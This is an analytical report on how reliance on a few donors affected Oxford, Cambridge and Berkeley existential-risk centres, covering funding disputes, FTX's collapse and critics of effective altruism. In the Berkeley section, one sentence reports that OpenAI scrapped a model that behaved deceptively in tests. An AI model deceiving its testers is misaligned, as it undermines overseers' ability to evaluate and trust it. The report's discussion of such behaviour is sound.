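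Public money may become more important. In *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023), CSER welcomed £10 million that the British government had just announced for research on extreme risks. The announcement did not promise CSER a share, and any suitable research group might hope for some of the money.

### Berkeley's professors

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) calls itself a multi-institution research group based at Berkeley. Its leader, Stuart Russell, holds an endowed chair and once headed the department of electrical engineering and computer sciences. CHAI's *Our People* lists ten faculty members, at Berkeley, Cornell, Michigan and Princeton. A few entries are badly out of date, including one for a psychologist who was due to move from Berkeley to Princeton in 2018. The list is therefore a better guide to how the centre works than to its current membership.

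The centre is part of the Berkeley AI Research Lab, and its executive director, Mark Nitzberg, also runs the lab's strategic outreach. The centre's postdoctoral researchers, most of whom work under Russell, have much less job security than the professors.

Its research is also easy for computer scientists to judge by their ordinary standards. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) counted 32 papers by the centre's students in the year to April 2023. Four students completed doctorates and went to DeepMind, Carnegie Mellon University, the Berkeley lab and FAR.ai, a new AI safety organisation. That year the centre's researchers also helped show, in a paper accepted by a leading machine-learning conference, that a simple strategy could beat superhuman programs at the board game Go. A computer scientist could admire that result without believing that AI might cause human extinction, because this kind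 of weakness matters to anyone who wants reliable software.

This gave the Berkeley centre an advantage that Bostrom's institute could not have gained through tact. Computer science departments already study how to make machines do what people want, so Russell could offer his colleagues a new approach to a familiar problem. The ethics of extinction, which the Global Priorities Institute studied, similarly fits within philosophy, but a philosophy faculty has less reason to employ forecasters or biosecurity experts.

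Berkeley's administration was sometimes too slow for the centre. BERI, the outside charity that serves university researchers, gave an example in a funding proposal (BERI, 2017). The centre organised its first workshop at short notice and outside working hours. University staff were not available, so BERI hired an event coordinator. It also lent the centre a web developer while the centre tried to hire its own through Berkeley.

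These examples show gaps in the university's services, not a dispute with it. In the proposal, Gianna Kone, a Berkeley administrator who worked for Russell, praised BERI's help. BERI chose her statement to persuade a funder, so it isn't neutral evidence, but it does show that at least one administrator saw the charity as help for her office and not as an attempt to escape it. The arrangement also lasted, as the centre's staff page lists Russell's own assistant as a BERI employee.

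The lack of a known quarrel at Berkeley is only weak evidence that relations were good. Much of what outsiders know about the conflict at Oxford comes from people who spoke after they had left or the institute had closed. Russell and his colleagues still work at Berkeley and have little to gain from complaining in public about its administrators.

The centre was active in 2026. It invited about 250 people to a four-day meeting in California that June, according to CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026). In the autumn, The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* quoted Russell, still a Berkeley professor, welcoming OpenAI's decision to scrap a model that had behaved deceptively in tests.

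The Berkeley centre may run short of money next. Open Philanthropy's renewal, the largest recorded grant to the centre, was for five years from 2021 and so should run out around 2026. If nobody replaced it, the professors could continue to supervise students and apply for other grants, but the centre would probably have to let some researchers and support staff go. It could shrink a long way without disappearing because its professors have permanent posts, which fewer people at the Oxford institutes had.

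### How much can four cases show?

There are only four cases, including the Future of Humanity Institute, and the centres differ in many ways, so some feature would probably distinguish the two survivors by chance. Their close involvement in university degrees, which the two Oxford institutes lacked, may therefore not explain their survival. Suppose we compare the centres on six independent features, each of which two centres have and two lack, and none of which affects survival. Each feature has a one-in-six chance of belonging to exactly the two survivors, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (5/6)⁶, or about two in three.

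Both closed institutes belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and both survivors are at other universities. A simpler explanation, then, is that the Faculty may have been a bad place for any donor-funded institute, however well it behaved. The main evidence against this is that the Global Priorities Institute was able to hire during the freeze, but its closure remains unexplained, so the possibility can't be ruled out.

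Comparing the two institutes inside the Faculty in 2021 gives better evidence than looking at which centres survived, because the two shared a host, a period and one of their main donors. Only the institute that wrote conventional philosophy could hire; the other had a long record of ignoring procedures. This supports the view that disciplinary fit and cooperation matter, but we can't separate their effects because the same institute had both. Ó hÉigeartaigh's monthly meetings with the Faculty's administrator suggest that cooperation helped by itself, because relations improved while the research stayed the same.

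The Cambridge case makes disciplinary fit look less essential. CSER never fitted neatly into one subject, and the university eventually created an institute where it didn't have to. Oxford could in principle have done something similar for Bostrom's researchers, but they would have needed senior allies to argue for it, whereas CSER had many professors on its board.

Survival up to 2026 is also provisional. CHAI is ten years old, and CSER was still arguing for a permanent director at twelve. In 2019 the Future of Humanity Institute was fourteen, had more staff than ever and had recently won the largest donation in its Faculty's history. Anyone comparing the four centres that year would probably have picked it as the most likely to last.

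## What did reliance on a few donors do to the centres and their research?

Some researchers at these centres feared that criticising effective altruism's ideas would cost them funding, but no donor is known to have punished a centre for its research. Donors influenced the work mainly by choosing whom to fund. Relying on so few donors also put the centres at risk of losing funding if one went bankrupt or lost interest in a subject.

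### The "Democratising Risk" dispute

The best-known complaint about donors came from Carla Zoe Cremer of the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). In *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), they objected that the most influential work in their field rests on a "techno-utopian approach", a combination of three views that few people hold all at once. Transhumanists believe that posthuman lives could be far better than ours. Total utilitarians think the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, and strong longtermists think that effects on the far future should often decide what we do now.

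Their main example was Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, under which a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" is an existential catastrophe. A world where people lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology would then belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study how extinction might happen separately from how bad it would be, and to give the public more say in what to do about it. They also listed the field's wealthy donors in a note and suggested that the techno-utopian worldview "appears to resonate with key funders".

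Cremer (2021) made the allegation about silencing in an accompanying forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. She wrote that the paper had gone through 28 versions and about 20 reviewers, half of them chosen because they were likely to be sceptical. She said senior scholars had privately told her and Kemp that criticising effective altruism's central figures would cut them off from its donors, such as Open Philanthropy, and that some of these scholars had tried to stop publication. Cremer admitted that she and Kemp did not know whether the fear was justified, but thought that a field with such a "chilling effect" was "neither free nor fair".

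The funders who replied said they would not retaliate. Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, said he was sorry to hear about the authors' experience and offered to help fund detailed critical work. Another grantmaker, whom other commenters call Nick, promised that such criticism "wouldn't count as a black mark" in his decisions. A third respondent wrote that whoever had warned the authors "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy".

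Denials like these are easy for a funder to make, but Cremer largely accepted them. She replied that the senior scholars' arguments had not convinced her either, and that her own dealings with people at Open Philanthropy suggested the opposite. She was worried because people with influence over junior researchers' jobs and money had expected the donor to retaliate and had acted on that expectation. This is the most credible version of the charge, because it doesn't require any donor to have done anything wrong. A donor also can't solve the problem by promising not to retaliate, because a junior researcher who wants a new contract still has to satisfy a nervous supervisor, and the supervisor has more reason to be nervous if there is no second donor to ask.

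Grant records can't show whether Open Philanthropy would have retaliated over the paper. Open Philanthropy had no recorded grants to CSER to withdraw, and Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had stopped the Future of Humanity Institute from raising money about a year before the paper appeared.

Some readers thought the paper was criticised simply because it was weak. One complained that the authors tried to cover too much and often asserted their case, with a citation or two, instead of arguing for it. The complaint has some force, since the paper covers population ethics, risk assessment and democratic theory. But a reviewer can criticise a weak paper without mentioning how donors will react to it.

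### Criticism from a donor-funded institute

The philosopher David Thorstad criticised the case for spending on existential risk while he worked at the Global Priorities Institute, which Open Philanthropy was funding. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) argued that believing the risk is very high tends to weaken the case for reducing it. If humanity will probably die out soon from one cause or another, removing a single cause gains it little time.

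In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) then challenged particular estimates. Bostrom had assumed that the Earth could support 10¹⁶ more human lives over the next billion years. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would therefore be worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸, or 100 million lives.

Bostrom applied that cut to cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at any time in those billion years, so it is larger than it sounds. People today can affect mainly the risk in nearby centuries. If the risk in each century is r, humanity's chance of surviving ten million centuries is (1 − r)^10,000,000. For that chance to reach even 10⁻⁸, r must be below about two in a million. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, so the risk per century would have to fall about 100,000-fold.

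Thorstad's second example was a biosecurity study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed a constant population of ten billion for the next million years, and one of their three methods gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved.

Thorstad pointed out that the other dangers would remain. If the total risk is 20% per century, humanity can expect to last only about five more centuries, not ten thousand. Each century contains 10¹² years of life (ten billion people for 100 years). At the low end of this method, the chance of a biological catastrophe is 0.00005 per century, so cutting it by 1% lowers it by 0.0000005. If the programme helps only in this century, it adds 0.0000005 × 10¹² ÷ 0.2, or 2.5 million years of life, at $100,000 per year of life.

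| Total risk per century | When the programme cuts biological risk | Cost per year of life |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | Every century | $18–50 |
| 20% | Every century | $7,100–20,000 |
| 20% | This century only | $35,000–100,000 |
| 1% | Every century | $18–50 |
| 1% | This century only | $1,800–5,000 |

Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. Biosecurity is far more cost-effective than that in the original estimate, but not if the programme helps only this century, even when the total risk is as low as 1%. Thorstad's third objection was that such estimates assume a large, steady population, although standard demographic models show a significant chance that the population will fall well below a billion.

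This argument's weak point is its assumption that every century is equally dangerous. If humanity is going through an unusually risky period and will soon be safe for good, surviving this century would secure a very long future, and even a small cut in today's risk would be worth a great deal. Thorstad acknowledged this possibility, the "time of perils", but mostly left it out of the 2023 paper. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a December 2025 reply by a defender of work on existential risk, rejected his conclusions but called his objections "consistently thoughtful".

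Right or wrong, Thorstad's papers are good evidence that researchers at the Global Priorities Institute could disagree with its donors. He criticised the director of another institute in the same Faculty, and one of the estimates he questioned came from Hilary Greaves, the founder of his own institute. The Global Priorities Institute published both papers in its own series, and the journal *Ethics* accepted the second. Open Philanthropy was still making grants to the institute in October 2023, a year and a half after the first paper.

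But Thorstad accepted total utilitarianism for the sake of argument and did not attack donors. Cremer and Kemp rejected the whole framework, and Cremer's post called for "breaking up big funding bodies". A donor could welcome a corrected cost estimate and still resent a call to break up funders. We also cannot count the papers that other researchers decided not to write.

### Did flexible money free the Future of Humanity Institute?

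Staff at the Future of Humanity Institute blamed ordinary academic and corporate funding for distorting their research. Sandberg concedes that the institute may have written many of its early papers to fulfil grants, and he describes some topics as chosen "just to pay the bills". The institute began to move away from human enhancement around 2010, after the EU project on the subject had ended. Academic and public interest remained strong, but the subject seemed likely to affect the world much less than AI and global catastrophes.

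The institute's old complaint about having to chase academic money was partly an appeal to private donors. The institute added that it would be unfortunate if they saw the less relevant work as a reason not to give. That doesn't make the complaint false, but the institute had a financial motive for making it.

The institute's output also only partly supports the claim. Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* before Open Philanthropy made any recorded grant to the institute. The Oxford Martin School tied its funding to research on future technology, yet that programme produced Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's widely cited estimate that 47% of jobs may be at risk from automation. The European Research Council, a public funder, paid for work on decisions under radical uncertainty, a subject close to the institute's central interests.

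Open Philanthropy's grants mainly let the institute do more at once. Staff could set up their own subgroups, and research scholars could choose their own questions, which gave them more freedom than writing reports for an insurer would have.

Sandberg credits the freedom to money from a foundation that was "aligned with FHI's mission". That alignment makes the donor's influence hard for the staff to judge, because a donor who picks researchers with the same priorities never has to interfere with them. Amlin's interest in catastrophe models felt like a distraction because most of the staff would rather have studied something else. Open Philanthropy earmarked its 2018 money for subjects that they already thought important, so its preferences felt much less like a restriction.

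### What studies of other funders have found

Most of the research on how funders influence science concerns companies. *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research*, a Canadian case study, describes a well-established "funding effect" across many fields, in which studies sponsored by companies are more likely to reach conclusions that favour the sponsor, whatever the quality of their methods. Likely reasons include suppressing unfavourable results and choosing study designs that tend to produce favourable ones.

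A sponsor can also mislead the public by funding sound research on a convenient question. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study by Fabbri and colleagues, which found that 40% of research projects sponsored by the food industry looked at lack of physical activity, while 10% looked at highly processed food. Even if every project was accurate, together they would have drawn attention away from what people eat. This is the closer parallel for existential-risk centres, because the main worry about them is which dangers they study.

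According to *Whose shoulders is health research standing on*, some investigations found that industry funding shifted university research towards companies' needs, while others found no significant shift. These investigations relied on surveys, interviews or case studies, and researchers may overlook outside influences on their own choice of topic. Sandberg's account of how free the institute was may have the same weakness.

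*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) covers 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, and identifies funders from the papers' acknowledgements rather than the authors' employers. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 10% of the papers, and public or non-profit bodies funded 51%. About 12% of the company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. Company-funded papers also cited one another slightly more often than other papers did.

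These figures don't show that money changed anybody's conclusions, because companies may have backed stronger teams or given them more computing power. The study also groups non-profit funders with governments, so it can't isolate Open Philanthropy's influence. It does suggest that an independent comparison group would be hard to find. Gnewuch and Ruas cite earlier work in which 59% of leading-journal papers on AI's ethical and social effects had an author with financial ties to large technology companies. An AI researcher who takes no money from effective altruism's donors may still depend on a company with its own interests.

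### What a fair test would compare

*Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* uses a better design for detecting bias. It compares reviews with different funders on a single question, the effect of artificially sweetened drinks on weight. It also checks whether each review's conclusions match its results. A further analysis leaves out reviews with no disclosed funder, because industry may have paid for some of them.

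A similar test of existential-risk research could use a question that people inside and outside the donor-funded centres have tried to answer, such as the value of a 1% cut in biological risk. Assessors would score each paper's assumptions and conclusions without knowing who had funded it. The test would have to include payments made through outside charities.

It would also have to separate influence from selection. Someone who already fears AI is more likely to apply to Open Philanthropy, and probably more likely to get a grant. Grant-holders could therefore be more worried about AI than other academics even if the money never changed anyone's mind. It would help to follow the same researchers before and after a change of funder, and the Future of Humanity Institute's shift to Open Philanthropy's money around 2017 is an obvious case. CSER has no recorded grants from Open Philanthropy, so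 it could serve as a comparison for how the field was changing anyway. Applicants whom the donor only just rejected would make an even better comparison, but outsiders don't know who they are.

Even then, there may be too few papers to detect a difference. Suppose that 20% of independent papers reject the case for giving existential risk priority, but only 10% of donor-funded papers do. With 40 papers in each group, roughly the number of philosophy papers the Global Priorities Institute lists for its seven years, the standard error of the difference is about 8 percentage points, so a 10-point gap could easily be due to chance. Each group would need about 100 papers for the gap to reach two standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

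### The collapse of FTX

For a few months in 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX seemed to offer a way out of dependence on Open Philanthropy. According to Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023), its Future Fund had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments by June 2022, and the recipients included at least 20 researchers. Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main backer, later said FTX's arrival had felt like the start of a more varied group of donors.

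The two donors had separate fortunes but were not fully independent of each other. MacAskill, who had offered to help fund critics in the "Democratising Risk" dispute, also advised the Future Fund. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund gave $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes the movement, and $15 million to Longview, an organisation with links to both MacAskill and the fund's Nick Beckstead. A researcher whose ideas had put off people at Open Philanthropy could not assume that the Future Fund would judge those ideas afresh.

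It is unclear whether any of the four centres held an FTX grant, and so had money to return, when FTX collapsed in November 2022. The Future of Humanity Institute probably did not have a large one, because Sandberg does not name FTX among its main funders and the Faculty had already frozen its fundraising when FTX's Future Fund was making grants. Individual researchers could still have received money. Korbinian Kettnaker, a doctoral student at Cambridge, though not necessarily at CSER, told Reuters that he had to abandon his studies in the philosophy of computer science when his FTX funding fell through.

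A person quoted anonymously in the trade magazine Financial Advisor said that about $90 million of the fund's promised grants would never be paid. Recipients who had already been paid risked having the bankruptcy estate demand the money back. Repaying a grant would be especially hard for a research group, which spends most of its money on salaries it can't recover.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit working on AI safety, decided to set aside its grant from FTX. A 2024 update to ARC's *Funding from FTX* reports that it returned the money to the FTX estate, less legal and administrative expenses. ARC had called the decision to set the money aside fairly easy, because it had not spent most of the grant and other supporters were ready to replace it. It recognised that the decision was harder for organisations that had spent the money and had poorer prospects of raising more. A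 centre with only one donor may therefore be unable to return tainted money even if it wants to.

Some recipients had been more careful. Fortune listed a $7.5 million pledge to Our World in Data, a research website, but Financial Advisor reported that the website and MITRE, a research non-profit, had held back because of red flags, which neither would specify. So warning signs were visible before the collapse. Universities might also have noticed them when checking donors, but those checks would not normally cover a grant made to a researcher personally.

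### Musk and the changing value of a donor's name

Elon Musk's support was good publicity in 2015, when Oxford put his name in the headline of its announcement. Six years later, Cremer and Kemp listed his $10 million donation to the Future of Life Institute and his seat on CSER's advisory board as indications of where the field's resources came from, as part of their case that a small, wealthy and unrepresentative group was backing the study of humanity's future.

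The Oxford Times still mentioned Musk's three-year grant when the Future of Humanity Institute closed, nine years after he gave it. As Musk became a more divisive public figure, some colleagues and possible donors probably found the association with him less welcome. It is plausible that this hurt the centres' reputations, but nobody has shown by how much, and there is no clear evidence that either centre lost staff, grants or partners because of him.

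### Good Ventures withdraws from some causes

In 2024 Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, decided to stop funding a handful of smaller causes and, by default, not to enter new ones. The causes it was leaving accounted for less than 5% of its annual grants, but a researcher who worked on one of them could lose their whole salary.

Good Ventures would not fund some research that Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore, including work on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration. The main reasons Moskovitz gave were that he felt he had to be able to defend what he paid for, and that he had limited time and energy for causes he did not find convincing. A donor is entitled to make that decision, but it means that the future of a research topic can depend on how willing one person is to defend it in public.

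Open Philanthropy responded by warning that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk, especially in work on global catastrophes. Moskovitz agreed that the causes needed more donors. He also accepted another participant's report that his decisions had produced a chilling effect among people around Open Philanthropy, though he had not intended one. This partly supports Cremer's earlier worry that people adjust their behaviour to what they think a donor wants.

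The Future of Humanity Institute had started a programme on digital minds, but it closed in April 2024, before the decision could affect it much. The Global Priorities Institute was more exposed because it still needed money for broad questions about the future. By October 2025 Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds, and to considering more proposals on "macrostrategy", the Future of Humanity Institute's name for its big-picture research. This came too late to help the Global Priorities Institute, which had closed about two months earlier. There is no evidence that the 2024 decision caused that closure.

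### Where the money was going in 2026

Resolution, a non-profit outside the universities that was formerly called Sequent, has since announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, for research on aligning AI with what people want. The grant consists of $108 million plus up to $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The full amount is about 3.7 times the $43.7 million that Open Philanthropy is recorded as awarding to three of the four university centres.

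Resolution went from a first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks. It can also pay well above academic rates and hire an engineer without a philosophy faculty's permission. Staff at the Future of Humanity Institute had wanted much of this. But Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only initial funder, so leaving the university system has not reduced the reliance on one donor. Resolution says it hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it has shown results.

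The size of the grant is unusual even for Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving (2026) described its $212 million share of a malaria-net programme, announced in August, as part of its largest grant ever. It has also continued to fund AI work at universities. In 2025, Open Philanthropy listed $775,000 for the InterACT Lab at Berkeley and $615,000 for the University of Illinois, alongside $4.1 million for Epoch, a non-profit that studies trends in AI. These are a few entries from a long list, but they show that a university lab could still get money for a particular programme of work.

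Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, has made the largest recent pledge to British universities. On 14 October 2026 it promised $250 million of computing power over five years. IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Pledges $250M to UK AI Safety Research* (2026) says this will support university-led research on the safety and security of advanced AI. The page's short description gives the sum in pounds and mentions three research groups, but the headline and article give it in dollars, at $50 million a year. Carrillo's *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (2026), published in Imperial College London's student newspaper, also gives the sum in dollars and names Imperial as a beneficiary.

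Nvidia's pledge of computing time is worth less to a research centre than $250 million in cash. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research*, reported that the universities would get access through Nvidia's cloud partners and that the parties had not yet agreed on anything. Universities can't pay researchers with computing time, so they would have to find money for salaries elsewhere. The pledge also favours experiments on large AI models over work that needs little computing, such as population ethics or the study of nuclear war. Nvidia sells the hardware used in these experiments, so the findings on company funding apply more directly to its pledge than to a foundation's grant.

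## Did famous universities lend prestige to effective-altruist priorities?

Famous universities did lend some prestige to effective-altruist priorities. Open Philanthropy wanted AI safety to have a place at a major university, and politicians and journalists consulted people from the centres, sometimes because of work that no journal had reviewed. But Oxford researchers had settled on many of these priorities before effective-altruist donors funded them, and many of the most prominent warnings about AI in 2023 came from organisations outside the universities.

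### The charge and the people who make it

Set out as an argument, the charge makes three claims:

1. Donors paid for work at Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley partly because those universities have such high standing.
2. Governments and journalists then treated the centres' staff as the voice of Oxford, Cambridge or Berkeley.
3. The staff had not earned that trust through ordinary scholarly scrutiny.

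If all three claims are true, officials and readers gave effective altruism's priorities more credit than the arguments for them deserved. The best-known critics each argue for part of this, and most care more about money or ideology than about universities.

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical-AI team until 2020, when she lost her job in a dispute over a paper on large language models. According to TIME, she says Google fired her and Google says she resigned. In 2022 she criticised effective altruism in Wired and in MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism*. In the latter she called it "very strange" that people who want to do the most good conclude that they must work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad, human-like abilities. She thought they were trying to justify spending billions on a science-fiction scenario while people starve.

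Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for the beliefs they hold responsible. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism, according to the *TESCREAL* page of DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. The first four are, roughly, hopes that technology will remake human beings and carry them into space, and the rationalists are an online community devoted to clear thinking. Torres, who spent ten years in this movement, told Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that AI safety and the leading AI companies both came directly out of it. Torres said that without these ideologies, "we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI right ...".

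In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres describes Nick Bostrom as a founder of longtermism whose Oxford institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Torres explains that the acronym TESCREAL began as shorthand, because many people in the story hold several of the beliefs it covers and listing them all for each person would have been unmanageable. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, calls the beliefs only loosely connected and asks whether the label is informative. The label does reflect real overlaps between people, but the ideas and offices that Bostrom shared with an effective altruist charity do not show that any official believed them because of Oxford.

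In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors studied how AI safety forms and sustains itself as an "epistemic community", a group with its own values and methods of producing knowledge. They analysed four places where this happens: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping communities had merged into one, that its recruiting and research reinforce each other, and that its members carry its ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations.

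The study deliberately excludes other communities, so it can't show that AI safety researchers are more insular than economists, for example, or than the AI ethics researchers who criticise them. University centres also play a fairly small part in it. None of the four places is a university centre, although some of the research presumably came from one. However, Ahmed told Hendrix about computer science professors who used money from FTX's Future Fund to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching and thought of it as just another grant. If she is right, they unintentionally lent their universities' names to a cause.

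### The half-billion-dollar estimate

In her criticism of the funding, communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt estimated that effective altruists had put half a billion dollars into what she calls the "AI existential risk" ecosystem, and later raised the figure to more than $1 billion. She explained the change in a post reproduced in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*. Her two summaries of public data, which gave totals of $500 million and $883 million, had both left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute.

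That money came from one gift, which *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) traces to Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, who donated it in cryptocurrency. Adding it to the summaries would mix money that one organisation received with money that other donors gave out. It would also count some dollars twice if the summaries include grants that the Future of Life Institute made from Buterin's gift.

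The half-billion figure is still believable. By 2022 Open Philanthropy alone had directed $260 million to risks from advanced AI, according to *MIT Technology Review*. Funding has since grown so fast that the estimate now looks small. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety at $400 million in 2025 and projects $1 billion for 2026.

However, the estimate provides very little information about universities. The four centres' traceable funding totals about $65 million over their whole lives, some of it from donors outside effective altruism. The table counts all $65 million as part of Weiss-Blatt's totals, an assumption that favours the critics.

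| Weiss-Blatt's total | How she reached it | Four centres' share, at most |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | Smaller summary | 13% |
| $883 million | Larger summary | 7% |
| About $1.1 billion | Smaller summary plus Buterin's gift | 6% |
| About $1.5 billion | Larger summary plus Buterin's gift | 4% |

At least 87% of the money therefore went somewhere else. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes Weiss-Blatt's map of the ecosystem as covering hundreds of separate entities, from university labs to blogs. Such a total doesn't distinguish money for a doctoral student's experiments from money for lobbying.

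David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, ignored that distinction in November 2025 when he cited Weiss-Blatt's work as evidence that "propaganda money" had turned Americans against AI. He pointed to polling in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. But many differences between the two countries besides Dustin Moskovitz's spending could explain that gap. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made a better argument when he told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears these billionaires talk about. If the donors were trying to buy public opinion, they don't seem to have persuaded most people to share their concerns.

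### Did donors want the universities' standing?

Open Philanthropy funded the Berkeley centre partly because it expected the centre to make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps turn their careers towards it. It also thought that people already working on the subject could give it more time and do better work. Neither reason depends on Berkeley's reputation with the public. Open Philanthropy also hoped to secure the topic's place within machine learning, which does concern reputation, but mainly among other AI researchers.

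Open Philanthropy was also studying how philanthropists build new fields, and its impression was that successful efforts very often included new academic centres. Stuart Russell appealed to it partly because it knew of no "comparably senior, mainstream academic" who was as focused on these risks. It also considered him an effective communicator with a good reputation throughout the field. Its mention of communication suggests that it cared about more than research results.

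Open Philanthropy later recommended $17,000 for a publicity firm, Press Shop, to promote Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which is about controlling advanced AI. This is the clearest case of an effective altruist donor paying to bring a Berkeley professor's views to the public. The sum was tiny, about 0.3% of the centre's launch grant, and there is nothing improper about promoting a book. Daniel Dewey, who investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy and helped decide how much to spend, had been hired a few years earlier as an AI safety researcher by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The critics are right that the donors and researchers in this field are closely connected.

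The oldest gift does not fit the charge well. James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest donation in its history, and only a small part of it paid for Bostrom's institute. According to Asterisk, Bostrom heard that Martin meant to fund research on the future and made his case to the university's fundraisers. Martin evidently wanted Oxford in particular, but he wanted it to host a whole school of research, not to give one cause credibility.

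The staff of the Future of Humanity Institute valued Oxford's name. They were reluctant to leave the university even after the Faculty of Philosophy had stopped them from hiring. They may also have wanted to stay near colleagues and doctoral students, but they could no longer recruit and had never had to teach, so the name must have been a large part of what Oxford still offered them.

In *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) drew on well over a hundred interviews about tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety. They found that effective altruists contested the authority of established experts and tried to direct academic research towards their own goals. One interviewee said of the movement's main advocates that "everybody is self-taught". Max Dalton, who later ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, had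 no background in tropical disease when he assessed research on it. He counted malaria, tuberculosis and HIV/AIDS as "neglected" diseases, although specialists had invented the term to distinguish other diseases from those three.

People who think an intelligent outsider can correct specialists have less need for a university to tell them what is true. If they fund a university centre anyway, it is reasonable to suspect that they care how it looks to others. This isn't proof, because a donor may simply need professors to train students, and only universities can award doctorates.

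### Did governments and the press listen because of the name?

The Future of Humanity Institute had a good deal of contact with governments. Sandberg names eight people from the institute who accepted invitations to present to the British parliament, including Bostrom, Toby Ord and Allan Dafoe. Dafoe also spoke to the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence. Ord and Nick Beckstead wrote a chapter on existential risk for the British government chief scientific adviser's 2014 report. Ord later advised the office of the UN secretary-general and contributed to a UN report on human development. Several junior researchers went on secondment to government to advise on technology policy.

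Bostrom's appearance at the United Nations in October 2015 was probably a committee briefing, which is much less of an honour than a speech to the General Assembly. Sandberg writes that the UN invited him to address the 70th General Assembly, while Asterisk describes a briefing to a committee. Both accounts can be true if the committee met during the Assembly's 70th session.

Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted Ord's popular book on existential risk, *The Precipice*, in his 2021 speech to the UN General Assembly. In the same year, researchers from the institute co-wrote *Future Proof*, a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, and the Paymaster General, a government minister, mentioned it favourably in a speech.

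All this shows that the researchers had access to policymakers, but not that policymakers deferred to them. Parliamentary committees often hear witnesses who disagree with one another, and a prime minister can borrow a phrase without accepting the argument behind it. Some of the invitations may have had nothing to do with extinction. Michael Osborne is on Sandberg's list, and his best-known work there was an estimate of how many jobs computers might take over. The list also comes from the institute, which had good reason to count its successes but not to record the officials who listened and did nothing.

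Oxford had its own policy of encouraging researchers to approach policymakers before Open Philanthropy gave the institute any money. Under its director Ian Goldin, the Oxford Martin School told its researchers that excellent work was not enough and that they had to answer the "so what?" question. It gladly supported their approaches to policymakers around the world. Critics who think researchers on the far future should have stayed away from ministers therefore have a complaint against the university as well as the donors.

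Groups that worked without a famous university's name help show how much the name mattered. By Sandberg's account, Dafoe's governance team did well after leaving Oxford, but it took its reputation with it, so its success doesn't clearly show that the name was unnecessary. The two open letters that made AI extinction front-page news in 2023 are better evidence, because they came from non-profits outside the universities. The Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to pause their largest experiments for six months, and the Center for AI Safety then published a one-sentence statement ranking AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

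Weiss-Blatt and colleagues illustrate the "extreme rhetoric" of that year with pieces by eight individuals or groups, including newspaper columnists, a historian and the heads of both these non-profits. They present none of the eight as a member of the four centres. If university prestige had been the main way these fears reached the public, one would expect at least one Oxford or Berkeley researcher near the top of such a list.

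Effective altruists also had other ways into government. Jacob Metcalf, a researcher at the non-profit Data & Society, told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist organisations spend $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress. A fellow who works in a congressional office every day probably has more influence there than a professor who testifies once.

Oxford's name did not always help, as Carrick Flynn's campaign for Congress shows. Flynn, who had worked at the university's Future of Humanity Institute, lost a 2022 Democratic primary in Oregon despite $11 million in support from a political committee that Sam Bankman-Fried funded. MIT Technology Review introduced him by his time at Oxford, but voters seem to have noticed the money instead, and one called him "Mr. Creepy Funds".

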